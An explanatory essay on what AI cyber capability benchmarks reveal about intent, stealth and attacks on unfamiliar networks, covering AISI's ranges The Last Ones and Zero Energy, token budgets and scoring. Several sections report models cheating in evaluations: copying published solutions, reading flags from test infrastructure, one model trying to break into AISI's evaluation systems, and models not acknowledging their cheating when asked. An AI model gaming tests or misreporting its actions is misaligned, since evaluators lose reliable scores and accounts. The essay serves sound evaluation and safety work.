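# What cyber capability benchmarks can and cannot show about intent, stealth and attacks on unfamiliar networks

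## What a cyber capability benchmark measures

A cyber capability benchmark is a fixed set of hacking tasks, run under stated conditions, used to score what an AI model can do when told to. Outside laboratories run these tests on models for developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and governments run their own. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' cyber skills since 2023 and keeps building harder tests as models improve, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

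People read the scores as evidence about real attacks. After two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in late 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to revisit their risk assessments, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported. The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Both reactions are reasonable, but it is hard to know how much weight to give each. A high score does not settle whether the model or its user means harm, whether an attack would stay undetected, whether it would work on a network that nobody prepared for the test, or whether it would succeed despite decoys (fake machines, files or credentials meant to mislead or expose an intruder).

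### Puzzles, ranges and agents

The smallest common test is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a self-contained security puzzle. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes the usual form, in which the player connects to a vulnerable server, exploits its weaknesses and returns a string hidden there, called the flag. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines on which an attacker can carry out a whole attack. Designers often build a planted route into a range, which is a chain of weaknesses that ensures a solution exists. On an unmapped network, the attacker doesn't know the layout, weaknesses or defences, and nobody knows of a solution in advance.

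A language model on its own only produces text. To attack anything, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal is called an agent. Testers also set a token budget, which limits how much text the model can read and write in one run, and therefore how much computation it can use.

A score therefore measures a model together with its agent software, prompt and limits. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports results for each pairing of model and agent software. GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex, while Claude Opus 4.7 and two Chinese models, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ran in Claude Code. One of the prompts allows the agent 500 rounds of action and urges it to use as many as possible. The score also depends on how the target is set up. Irregular, a testing laboratory that works with OpenAI and Anthropic, defines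 each test by an environment, an objective and a configuration (starting access, tools, information, budget). Its *FrontierCyber* notes that installing one default application can create or remove a way in.

### From question sets to long operations

Benchmark formats have changed fast. According to Ghanem, testers in 2023 mostly graded written answers to questions, and AISI then moved to CTFs, adapting public ones and commissioning its own. *Cybench* (2024) gathered 40 professional-level tasks from CTF competitions and measured each task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it. Without hints, the models of that year solved no task that had taken people more than 11 minutes; the hardest had taken 24 hours and 54 minutes. By 2026, according to *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), Anthropic was describing Cybench as saturated, with pass rates near 100%. Models saturated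 other tests too. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a Stanford survey on evaluations that were meant to last for years but were saturated in months. Testers turned to ranges and multi-stage scenarios, partly because the CTF puzzles had become too easy and partly because they had never looked much like an attack.

*On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security*, by Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues, describes how capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges differ from real intrusions. CTF designers make their targets overtly vulnerable and include hints. Most puzzles involve a single machine, and published solutions end up in training data. Real intruders spend much of their effort after the first break-in, moving from machine to machine. The paper cites an estimate that this movement takes 80% of attackers' time, though the figure comes from a security vendor's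 2016 white paper and is only a rough guide. In the six benchmarks the paper mapped, such movement accounted for between 0% and 11% of the tasks.

Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found that GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded about 80% of the time on single tasks in exploitation and in simulated network attacks, but solved none of Irregular's long scenarios. Irregular attributed these failures to weak sequencing and recovery, since the model had the individual techniques.

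Models that perform similarly on single steps can perform very differently on whole attacks, partly because the success probabilities of the steps multiply. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the length of AISI's range The Last Ones, and each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others. The whole attack then succeeds about 19% of the time (0.95³²). At 99% per step the figure is about 72%, and at 90% it is about 3%.

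Independence is a strong assumption, though, and it can make the estimate too low or too high. If an agent notices a failed step and gets one more independent try, its success rate per step rises from 95% to 99.75%, and its success rate for the whole chain rises to about 92%. But if there is one step the agent can never do, it will never complete the chain, whatever its average success rate per step. Evaluations therefore need to measure how well an agent recovers from failed steps and whether it can do the hardest one, and a set of separate puzzles gives little information on either.

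Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* is an attempt to measure them. Its designers start from real incidents, extract the decisions and constraints the attackers faced, and turn these into attack trees, branching diagrams in which each step lists what must be true before it is possible. They then build a new environment around the tree. The benchmark has three levels: a single skill, a path along one branch of the tree, and a full campaign with several possible routes, friction and uncertainty. Some scenarios include simulated employees who respond to manipulation, and monitoring tools that react to the intruder. The designers record how a run goes wrong, for instance through a bad choice of branch, a dead-end plan, or actions that no longer fit the real state of the network.

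Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that no model can have memorised them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking how realistic they are. It concedes that simulated environments cannot fully reproduce a working organisation's defences and people, and that its tools for tracking how errors build up over a long run are still coarse.

### How testers score a run

A recovered flag is the simplest score because a program can check it by comparing two strings. But an agent that fails at the last step gets the same zero as one that fails at the first, so testers add partial credit. *Cybench* splits its tasks into subtasks, and AISI counts the steps completed on its 32-step range. In FrontierCyber, Irregular leaves markers that only a successful intruder could see. For example, it installs an app with a unique name on a phone. If that name appears in the reasoning of a model that is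 supposed to be confined to the browser, the model has very probably reached information outside the browser, even if it never reaches the objective.

A model can also obtain a flag by cheating. Kouremetis, of the security firm Dreadnode, ran 22 models on 23 tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 logs. Under the plainest prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution or reading the flag from the test infrastructure. They passed without cheating in 26.1% of runs. Earlier audits found much less cheating (3.4% of successful runs in one of them), so the rate probably depends a good deal on the set-up and on how closely the auditor looks. Even so, a pass rate is hard to trust without an audit.

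Evaluators also have to choose how to combine the results of several runs. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved 7 of 11 CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 28% across attempts. For a later model, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports 9 of 10 scenarios solved at least once and an average of 59%. The "at least once" figure rises with the number of attempts. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten runs. The "at least once" figure matters more for an attacker who can retry freely, and the average matters more for one whose first failed attempt will alert the defenders.

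Luck also affects benchmark scores. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. That gives an estimated success rate of 30%, but with so few attempts the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 7% to 65%. The result is compatible with any true rate in that range, because a rate below the range would produce three or more successes less than 2.5% of the time, and a rate above it would produce three or fewer just as rarely.

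A newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the same range in 6 of 10 attempts, with an interval of about 26% to 88%. It may well be the better attacker, but if the two models were equally good and had nine successes in twenty runs between them, a gap at least this wide would arise by chance about 37% of the time. Zero successes in ten runs is also weak evidence, because the true success rate could still be as high as about 31%. These intervals cover only chance variation across repeated runs on the same range with the same settings, so they don't show how the model would do elsewhere.

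### Capability, propensity and intent

Capability is what a model can do under given conditions when someone directs it to do it. AISI said that Mythos Preview carried out attacks when "explicitly directed and given network access to do so", as quoted in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Testers also remove obstacles. AISI's *Incident Report* describes deliberately permissive conditions, with some safety filters off, and OpenAI explains that AISI measured its models' underlying capability by switching off the classifiers that normally screen them for dangerous cyber work. This is sensible if the aim is to find out what the model could do in the worst case, but the score does not estimate what an ordinary customer could get from the product.

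Propensity is how often a model does something without being told to, over a stated set of situations. The situations need to be stated because the rate can change a lot from one to another. In Kouremetis's experiment, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% under the plain prompt to 8.5% under one that listed the forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure. Eight models still produced cheated passes under the harshest prompt, and stricter wording led four models to cheat more. Each model's cheating rate therefore applies only to these tasks and the instructions it was given.

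Intent is the aim of an attack, and it may be the user's, the model's or both. A benchmark supplies that aim. The sample prompt in *AgentCyberRange* begins its rules by stating that all actions in the environment are authorised, so a model that attacks is following a legitimate request. Its behaviour in the test doesn't show what it would do for a malicious user or without being asked to attack.

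*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes how dangerous a model is from how obedient it is. One model may obediently help a malicious user, and another may break rules while trying to be helpful. Cheating on a benchmark looks like the second case. An agent that reads the flag from the test's own files is pursuing the tester's goal, and a wish to do harm is not needed to explain its behavior. A measured propensity to overstep is therefore a reason to worry about what an agent will do, but only weak evidence of its motive.

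### Three rules of inference

A single genuine success shows that the model can do the task under the test conditions, even if later attempts fail. How much it shows about real attacks depends on those conditions. For example, GPT-6 Astra found a previously unknown flaw in the JavaScript engine of a common browser and used it to run its own code. This is a serious result, but Irregular adds that the test configuration had switched off the browser's sandbox, the barrier that confines a compromised page, and that a complete attack on an ordinary installation would need another flaw to get through it.

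A failure shows inability only if the model had enough tokens and good tools. AISI caps most of its short tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that the cap and its simple scaffold lead it to underestimate what the models can do. With the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and when AISI lifted the cap, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too. On ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and judges that performance would probably keep rising with more. Irregular similarly cautions that GPT-5.2-Codex, which scored zero on the long scenarios, might score higher with a different scaffold.

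A model's failure on a task is stronger evidence that it lacks the capability when extra tokens have stopped helping, when several scaffolds give the same result, and when experts have tried to guide the model to a solution. Ghanem describes expert sessions at AISI in which a person gives the model hints to see what it needs to solve a hard task. Even then, testers can establish only that they did not find a way to get the model to succeed.

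A benchmark result applies to another setting only to the extent that the two are alike in relevant ways. AISI says that in its set-up, with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided those tasks resemble the ones in the suite. On another benchmark, Mythos Preview, with occasional human hints, reached the highest tier of exploitation for 21 of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits*, David Brumley of the security firm Bugcrowd said that this result may not hold for web applications.

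"What matters" here means whatever the agent's success depended on, which excludes details like the fictional company's name. If the agent got in through a planted weakness, it matters whether the other network has a similar one, and if it needed forty noisy attempts, whether anyone is monitoring that network.

Even two editions of one benchmark can differ enough that their scores aren't comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges in Irregular's first assessment and 34 of 226 in the later comparison with GPT-6 Astra. Irregular allows comparisons only between models that it ran on the same version of the challenges at the same time, because flaws become public and vendors patch them.

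Some critics discount the tests because the results may not carry over to real networks. David Slater, a co-founder of the AI security firm Armadin, complained that existing tests cover only the fundamentals and are "very far away" from measuring danger in a real environment, as The Next Web's *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests built to measure them* (2026) reported. He is right about what the tests measure, but real environments are not necessarily harder. Haigh noted that the simulated network in AISI's latest tests may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. An unrealistic range can overstate the danger because it leaves out defenders, or understate it because its network is better maintained than the average company's. Nobody can tell which effect is larger without examining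 the particular network.

### Four open questions

Applying the rules to intent, stealth, unmapped networks and decoys shows which observations are missing. Stealth here means carrying out an attack without defenders detecting it in time to stop it. An active defender is a person or program that watches a network and responds during an attack.

| Open question | Why a typical score leaves it open | Observation that would answer it |
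|---|---|---|
| Intent: does the model or its user mean harm? | The tester sets the goal and authorises the attack | For the model, how often it attacks unasked or against instructions over a stated set of situations, and what explains those cases; for the user, evidence about that person's aims |
| Stealth: would the attack stay undetected? | No one is watching, or an alarm costs no points | Runs against an active defender, with a record of when the defender noticed and whether that was in time |
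| Unmapped networks: would it work where nobody prepared a route? | The designers built the network, often with a planted route | Runs on networks built for other purposes, with the failures reported alongside the successes |
| Decoys: would it survive deception? | The range holds few false leads or none | Runs on the same network with and without decoys, comparing success, time taken and detection |

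Existing formats could capture some of these observations. Ghanem says that an agent's ability to avoid a monitoring system is probably the first thing he would want to check, and that good monitoring is very hard to find in CTFs; substantial red herrings are just as unlikely there. Irregular writes that FrontierCyber could require a model to reach its objective without setting off specified alerts. CyScenarioBench already has monitoring tools, but Irregular's published results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra give only success rates on it, not how many runs went undetected. Even a more realistic range would not reveal the user's intent, because in a benchmark the user is the tester.

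## The Last Ones: a simulated network with a planted route and no defenders

The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, simulates an attack on a small company's internal network. The network has around 20 machines on four subnets, or separate segments. The agent starts with network access but no usernames or passwords. According to the technology news site The Decoder, it has to find weaknesses, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Such estimates are rough. AISI warns that other experts might be faster or slower even on its short tasks, more than a third of which it timed with human experts.

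The security firm SpecterOps designed and built the ranges for AISI. The firm says on its sales page, *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations*, that it bases its scenarios on attack paths its staff have carried out in clients' networks, and that each scenario has a known completion path. OpenAI's description of AISI's ranges in its safety documentation for GPT-5.5 fits this account. The weaknesses it lists are unpatched software, misconfigurations and reused credentials, all of which are common in working systems.

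The individual steps are therefore fairly realistic, but the chain is less so, because the designers made sure that each weakness leads to the next. This means a persistent agent always has a route to find. A real company with the same weaknesses might have no complete route from the entry point to the database, or it might have several.

### Results from March to July 2026

AISI published a study in March 2026 that tested seven language models on two ranges, The Last Ones and an industrial range called Cooling Tower. The following month, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 runs. The model averaged 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished.

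The runs were more uneven than these averages suggest. Three complete runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps, only a little more than Opus 4.6's average. About four fifths of the gap between the two models comes from the three complete runs.

The published results for GPT-5.5 differ. OpenAI's documentation, which covers pre-launch tests, reports 1 complete run in 10. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports 2 in 10, citing results that AISI had released a few days earlier. In May, AISI itself reported 3 in 10 without explaining the increase. By then it was testing a newer checkpoint (a saved version) of Mythos Preview, but it mentioned no such change for GPT-5.5. New runs, a different version of the model or a reassessment of the old runs could each explain the difference.

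Chance alone could also explain the different counts. If GPT-5.5's true completion rate were 20%, a set of ten runs would contain one, two or three completions about 77% of the time. Adding the counts to get 6 in 30 would be a mistake, because the later counts may include some of the earlier runs. Each report shows that GPT-5.5 can complete the range but failed in most of its attempts.

*AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported on 14 May that the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs. AISI concluded that a later version of the same model can change estimates of what the best systems can do, even without a new release. A score therefore applies to one checkpoint, which the product's name alone does not identify.

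By the summer, four publicly released closed-weight models, whose developers keep the parameters private, had completed the range, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The best two completed it in 6 and 7 of their 10 runs. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters. It completed the range in one of 10 runs. It completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models.

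An average of 28.5 out of 32 leaves little room to tell strong models apart. AISI predicted in April that ranges without defences would become too easy for this purpose. It has since built harder ones, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no planted route.

### Cooling Tower and the meaning of a failure

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. It has only seven steps, but no model completed it until May, after two models had finished the 32 steps of The Last Ones. The number of steps is evidently a poor guide to a range's difficulty.

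Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower in April, but it got stuck in the range's ordinary office IT sections, so the failure gave little information about the industrial part. AISI warned against concluding from the result that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

Any range built as a sequence has this problem. An agent that can't get past the third of seven steps earns nothing for the last four, even if it could have done them. Testers could check by starting the agent beyond the point where it stalled, but that would measure the later steps in isolation rather than the whole attack.

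Testers may know where an agent stopped without knowing why. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the record of steps whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to plan and sustain a long operation. If it lacked one skill, a hint or a better tool might let it finish, and it might do well on a network that did not require that skill. Trouble planning and sustaining long operations would probably make it stall on other networks too.

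In May, the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs. Solving it requires completing the industrial steps, so the newer checkpoint must have been able to do them. We still don't know whether the April version could have.

The Cooling Tower results alone do not establish that the model had improved. AISI did not state how many attempts the April version had. If it also had ten, and the three successes fell at random among the twenty runs, all three would land in the later ten about 11% of the time. The newer checkpoint also did better on The Last Ones, which makes a real improvement more likely. Either way, anyone whom the April failure had reassured about industrial systems would have had to give up that reassurance about a month later.

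### Small, weakly defended networks

AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview is at least capable of autonomously attacking "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone has gained access to the network. These qualifications reflect the design of the range, which has about 20 machines and which its designers made vulnerable. The task also gives the model access to the network, so the result does not show whether the model could have broken in from outside.

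The range is "weakly defended" in three ways. It has no active defenders, so nobody cuts off a machine that the agent has taken over, and the agent can keep working until it runs out of tokens. It has no defensive tooling, such as software that blocks malicious programs automatically. It also doesn't penalize the agent for actions that would set off security alerts, so a noisy attack scores as well as a quiet one.

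For these reasons, AISI said it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. The models had no reason to avoid detection on The Last Ones, so even a very noisy run would be poor evidence of how they behave when they need to hide, which only a range with defenders can measure.

The weaknesses on the range are common, and plenty of organisations have poor monitoring, so one could object that the conclusion is too cautious. AISI already allows for this by saying that the model can attack such systems and advising organisations to keep up with updates, access controls and logging. But the completed runs don't show how many real networks contain an unbroken chain of weaknesses, or how often an agent would find one that nobody had planted.

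The testers told the models to attack, so the results cannot show what the models intend. They do suggest that a malicious user would face less resistance from Kimi K3 than from the public versions of the US models. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the US closed-weight models' safeguards for the tests, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

### How the token budget changes the score

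The budget of 100 million tokens had a large effect on the results. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. If AISI had capped its runs at 10 million, it would have reported no completions, even for Mythos Preview. In the April comparison, the older models Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o had only 10 million tokens per run, so their failure to finish is weaker evidence of inability than the failure of Opus 4.6, which had the full budget.

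Extra tokens help in two ways. In a single long run, an agent can explore more of the network and repair its mistakes. Testers can also divide the same number of tokens among several shorter attempts, which raises the chance that one succeeds. Across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens used in any successful run rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would need, although individual tasks varied a good deal. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these most resemble a whole attack.

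AISI and Irregular measured the size of the effect on their private cyber tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the success rate grows roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, which means that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. If s is the success rate and T the budget, then

s ≈ a + b log₂ T,

where a is a constant and b is the gain from one doubling.

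AISI gives the example of a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Going from 2 to 50 million takes about 4.6 doublings, so b is about 5.4 percentage points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million. The formula can hold only over a limited range, since no success rate can exceed 100%. In AISI's tests, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. AISI adds that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate the true success rates precisely.

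The token budget also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI tracks how long a task can be, measured by the time an expert would need, for a model to complete it 80% of the time. For the best recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raises this length from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models benefit more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at the higher budget.

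More tokens do not help on every task. On a benchmark of health questions, every model's performance levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI suspects that the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see if it works, and smaller where feedback is missing, late or unreliable. Even in cyber tasks, more tokens cannot help some runs because the agent has already made a fatal mistake or is pursuing an approach that cannot work.

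Because performance on The Last Ones was still rising at 100 million tokens, the completion rates probably understate what the same models could do with a larger budget. A completed run is a real success however many tokens it used, but an attacker would need a similar budget to repeat it.

A full-length run is not expensive. According to AISI, it cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. None of these models is known to finish reliably. At $85 a run, a model that finished three runs in ten would cost about $280 per completed attack.

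The Last Ones has no defenders, however, so a longer run only costs more money. On a well-monitored network, a long run also gives defenders more time and more alerts to work with, and a failed attempt may get the intruder thrown out, so extra tokens may not raise the success rate there by as much as they do on this range.

### Cheating in AISI's cyber evaluations

Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, whereas a small budget has the opposite effect. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model in its analysis tried to cheat. AISI defines cheating as going outside the task's scope or breaking an explicit rule to reach the goal by a shortcut that the task should not allow. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target and probed the evaluation software for the answer. The Decoder's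 *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs.

AISI found the attempts by having a language model read the record of each run. This monitor can miss cases, so AISI treats the measured rates as lower bounds. More capable models did not cheat more often, so AISI thinks the details of a model's training affect cheating more than its capability does.

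Nobody had asked the models to cheat, so these rates are evidence of propensity, unlike the completion rates on The Last Ones. AISI calls this behaviour cheating without implying that a model means to deceive anyone. In AISI's most striking case, a mistake in the set-up had made the task impossible. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

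Testers can't rely on models to report their own cheating. When AISI asked, models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

None of this shows that cheating inflated the scores on The Last Ones. AISI counted attempts to cheat, many of which may have failed, and its description of the tasks fits its short flag-finding puzzles better than its ranges. It also reviews the transcripts of all its published capability evaluations by hand, and to the best of its knowledge the results include no successful cheating. That is a reasonable assurance, though reviewers can miss things. Cheating should also be easier to detect on a range than on a puzzle with a single flag, because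 a run that took its answer from the test software should lack many of the intermediate steps of a real attack.

An audit for cheating greatly changed one estimate by METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and counted cheating attempts as failures, it estimated that the model could complete tasks about 11.3 hours long half the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted those attempts as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours, far outside the range that its tasks can measure reliably. Excluding the attempts did not solve the problem, because it left several of the most informative long tasks with no data.

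An agent on The Last Ones sometimes reaches the database by a route the designers didn't plan, and an auditor then has to judge what the run shows. If the agent used an unplanned weakness in the simulated network, it did what a real intruder would do, and the run may be better evidence of capability than one along the planted route. If it broke into the AISI software that runs the test, it showed some hacking skill, but the run is no evidence that it could attack a company, because a company's network doesn't contain that software.

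## Zero Energy: a hardened network with no planted route

AISI consulted the NCSC on the harder ranges that followed The Last Ones. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has no planted route. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into it in every run they completed, without human help.

### The network and the task

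Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. SpecterOps, which also built The Last Ones, helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture.

According to Help Net Security, which draws on AISI's technical report, the network has three Active Directory forests, one each for the company's offices, network management and research. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and permissions, and a forest is a separate installation of it with its own administrators. An intruder who takes over the office forest therefore doesn't automatically control the research forest. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, which keeps their credentials off ordinary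 computers. The machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic, and endpoint protection looks for malicious activity and blocks it automatically.

The agent starts on a machine with standard security-testing tools and a network connection, but without an account on any of the company's domains. Its goal is to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain. As proof, it must submit the password hash of the domain's built-in administrator account. A hash is the scrambled form in which a computer stores a password. The testers gave the agents this objective and no hints.

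The hash is a good check on success because a program can verify it, an agent has practically no chance of guessing it, and there was no published solution to copy. AISI also monitored the agents separately to keep them within the limits of the test, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*.

SpecterOps has a commercial tie to OpenAI, whose models AISI tested. In June 2026 it announced that it would work with OpenAI in the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program (SpecterOps, 2026). There is no sign that this affected the result, but AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models. AISI expects to test models from other laboratories.

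### Results

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million AISI allows on The Last Ones.

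Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, so their success rates don't show which is the better attacker. The newer model was almost three times as fast, though, and cost about 60% less per run. Because there were no failures, the cost per run is also the cost per successful attack on this network.

### Why the missing route matters

The Last Ones has a planted route made of weaknesses that its designers already understood, most of them of kinds that experts have described publicly. A model can make a lot of progress on such a range by recognising familiar problems and working through them in order.

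The designers of Zero Energy did not know whether their network had a solution. To succeed, a model had to find something that the people who built and reviewed the network had missed, as an intruder into a well-run company must.

Because the network had no planted route, if every model had failed, AISI could not have told whether the models were too weak or the network had no opening. The Astra runs showed that there was an opening, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are stronger evidence that it was too weak, but they don't prove that it can't succeed. Twelve failures in twelve runs, for example, would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, and AISI says that better scaffolding or bigger budgets could improve results.

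The drawback of having no planted route is that testers can't easily measure partial progress. On The Last Ones, AISI can report that a failed run got through 18 of 32 steps. Zero Energy has no agreed list of steps, so someone has to read the logs to find out whether a failed agent was close to the goal or never got started.

Although the designers planted no route, the one the models found was not necessarily obscure, because the designers had made an ordinary mistake in a router. The steps the models had to take are a better guide to the difficulty than what the designers intended.

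According to AISI's technical report, which Help Net Security quotes, the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. The work drew on protocol analysis (the study of how machines exchange messages), operating-system internals and cryptography. AISI had not seen this behaviour on any earlier range. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, quotes AISI as suggesting that the models "may possess greater autonomous problem-solving capabilities" than their predecessors.

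The "may" is appropriate because earlier ranges had known routes and gave an agent less reason to do research, so an older model might have had some of this ability without needing it. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy supports AISI's interpretation. Comparing its logs with those of the Astra models would be a more direct test, because it would show whether the older model tried the same kind of research and did it badly, or never tried.

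If AISI's description is right, it gives more reason to expect success on other networks than the perfect scores do. A model that can investigate an unfamiliar system and work out what is wrong with it could do the same on many networks, not only those with one particular flaw.

### The routing error

AISI meant the agents to start outside the company's internal systems and first break into its externally exposed machines. But a misconfigured router let them directly reach protected internal services, including the domain controllers, the servers that manage a domain's accounts, though they still had no login credentials. AISI calls this position "assumed compromise", security testers' term for exercises that begin as if an intruder were already inside.

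Because of the error, the runs don't show whether either model could have got through the outer machines. But the error doesn't fully account for the successes. GPT-5.6 Sol failed even though it presumably had the same advantage, since the fault was in the range. Real routers have misconfigurations too. According to Help Net Security, the models also had to disguise where their connections came from before they could use the fault, so exploiting it was part of the attack.

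More seriously, all 23 successful runs took place on a network with this fault, so we can't use them to estimate how often either model would succeed once AISI has repaired the fault. For the next version, AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation and test two starting positions, one outside and one inside. This would separately measure whether a model can get in and what it can do once inside.

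The error also makes it harder to judge the speed of progress from this result. Engadget reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told it, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer". But the prediction was presumably about the network as designed, and the models faced an easier one. AISI does have other evidence that progress has been faster than it expected. CursDeGuvernare reports that AISI kept raising its forecasts during 2026 and that the models still exceeded them.

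### Missing protections, defenders and users

AISI switched off a group of Windows protections that use virtualisation to isolate sensitive data from the rest of the operating system, because they did not work well on the range's computers, which were virtual machines. One of these protections, Credential Guard, protects login secrets on a machine that an intruder has already taken over. It would have made it harder for an agent to collect credentials on one computer and use them on another. This might have blocked attack routes that relied on reusing credentials, but other routes would have stayed open.

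The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, so the network may have contained flaws that software makers had fixed by the time of the tests. An organisation that installs updates within hours, as the NCSC advises, might not have had the same flaws. Many organisations take longer, so this caveat matters more for the best-maintained networks than for ordinary ones.

Zero Energy had endpoint protection, which The Last Ones did not, and the models succeeded despite it. But the range had no security operations centre, the team that monitors alerts in a large organisation, and no person or AI system responded to incidents. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted nearly two days, so a competent team that noticed the intrusion in the first few hours would have had plenty of time to disconnect machines and reset passwords. The runs are not evidence of stealth because they don't show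 whether such a team would have noticed.

The company had no cloud services either. AISI acknowledges that a network entirely on a company's own premises is unusual today, since most organisations rely on outside providers for identity management and security tools. An attack on a cloud identity provider involves different software and different mistakes, so it could be easier or harder than the attack the models carried out.

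Leaving out real users probably made the range harder to attack. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* summarises the NCSC's annual report, which found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through public-facing applications, remote services, phishing or misuse of valid accounts. Phishing needs someone to deceive, and account misuse often begins with a password its owner reused or gave away. An agent on Zero Energy had nobody to trick, and the range also lacked the forgotten servers and old accounts that build up on a working network.

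The goal was also narrow. Administrative control usually lets an intruder steal data or shut systems down, but the agents did not have to do either. The test did not measure whether they could copy a large amount of research without anyone noticing, which is a separate task.

### Conditions that affected the models

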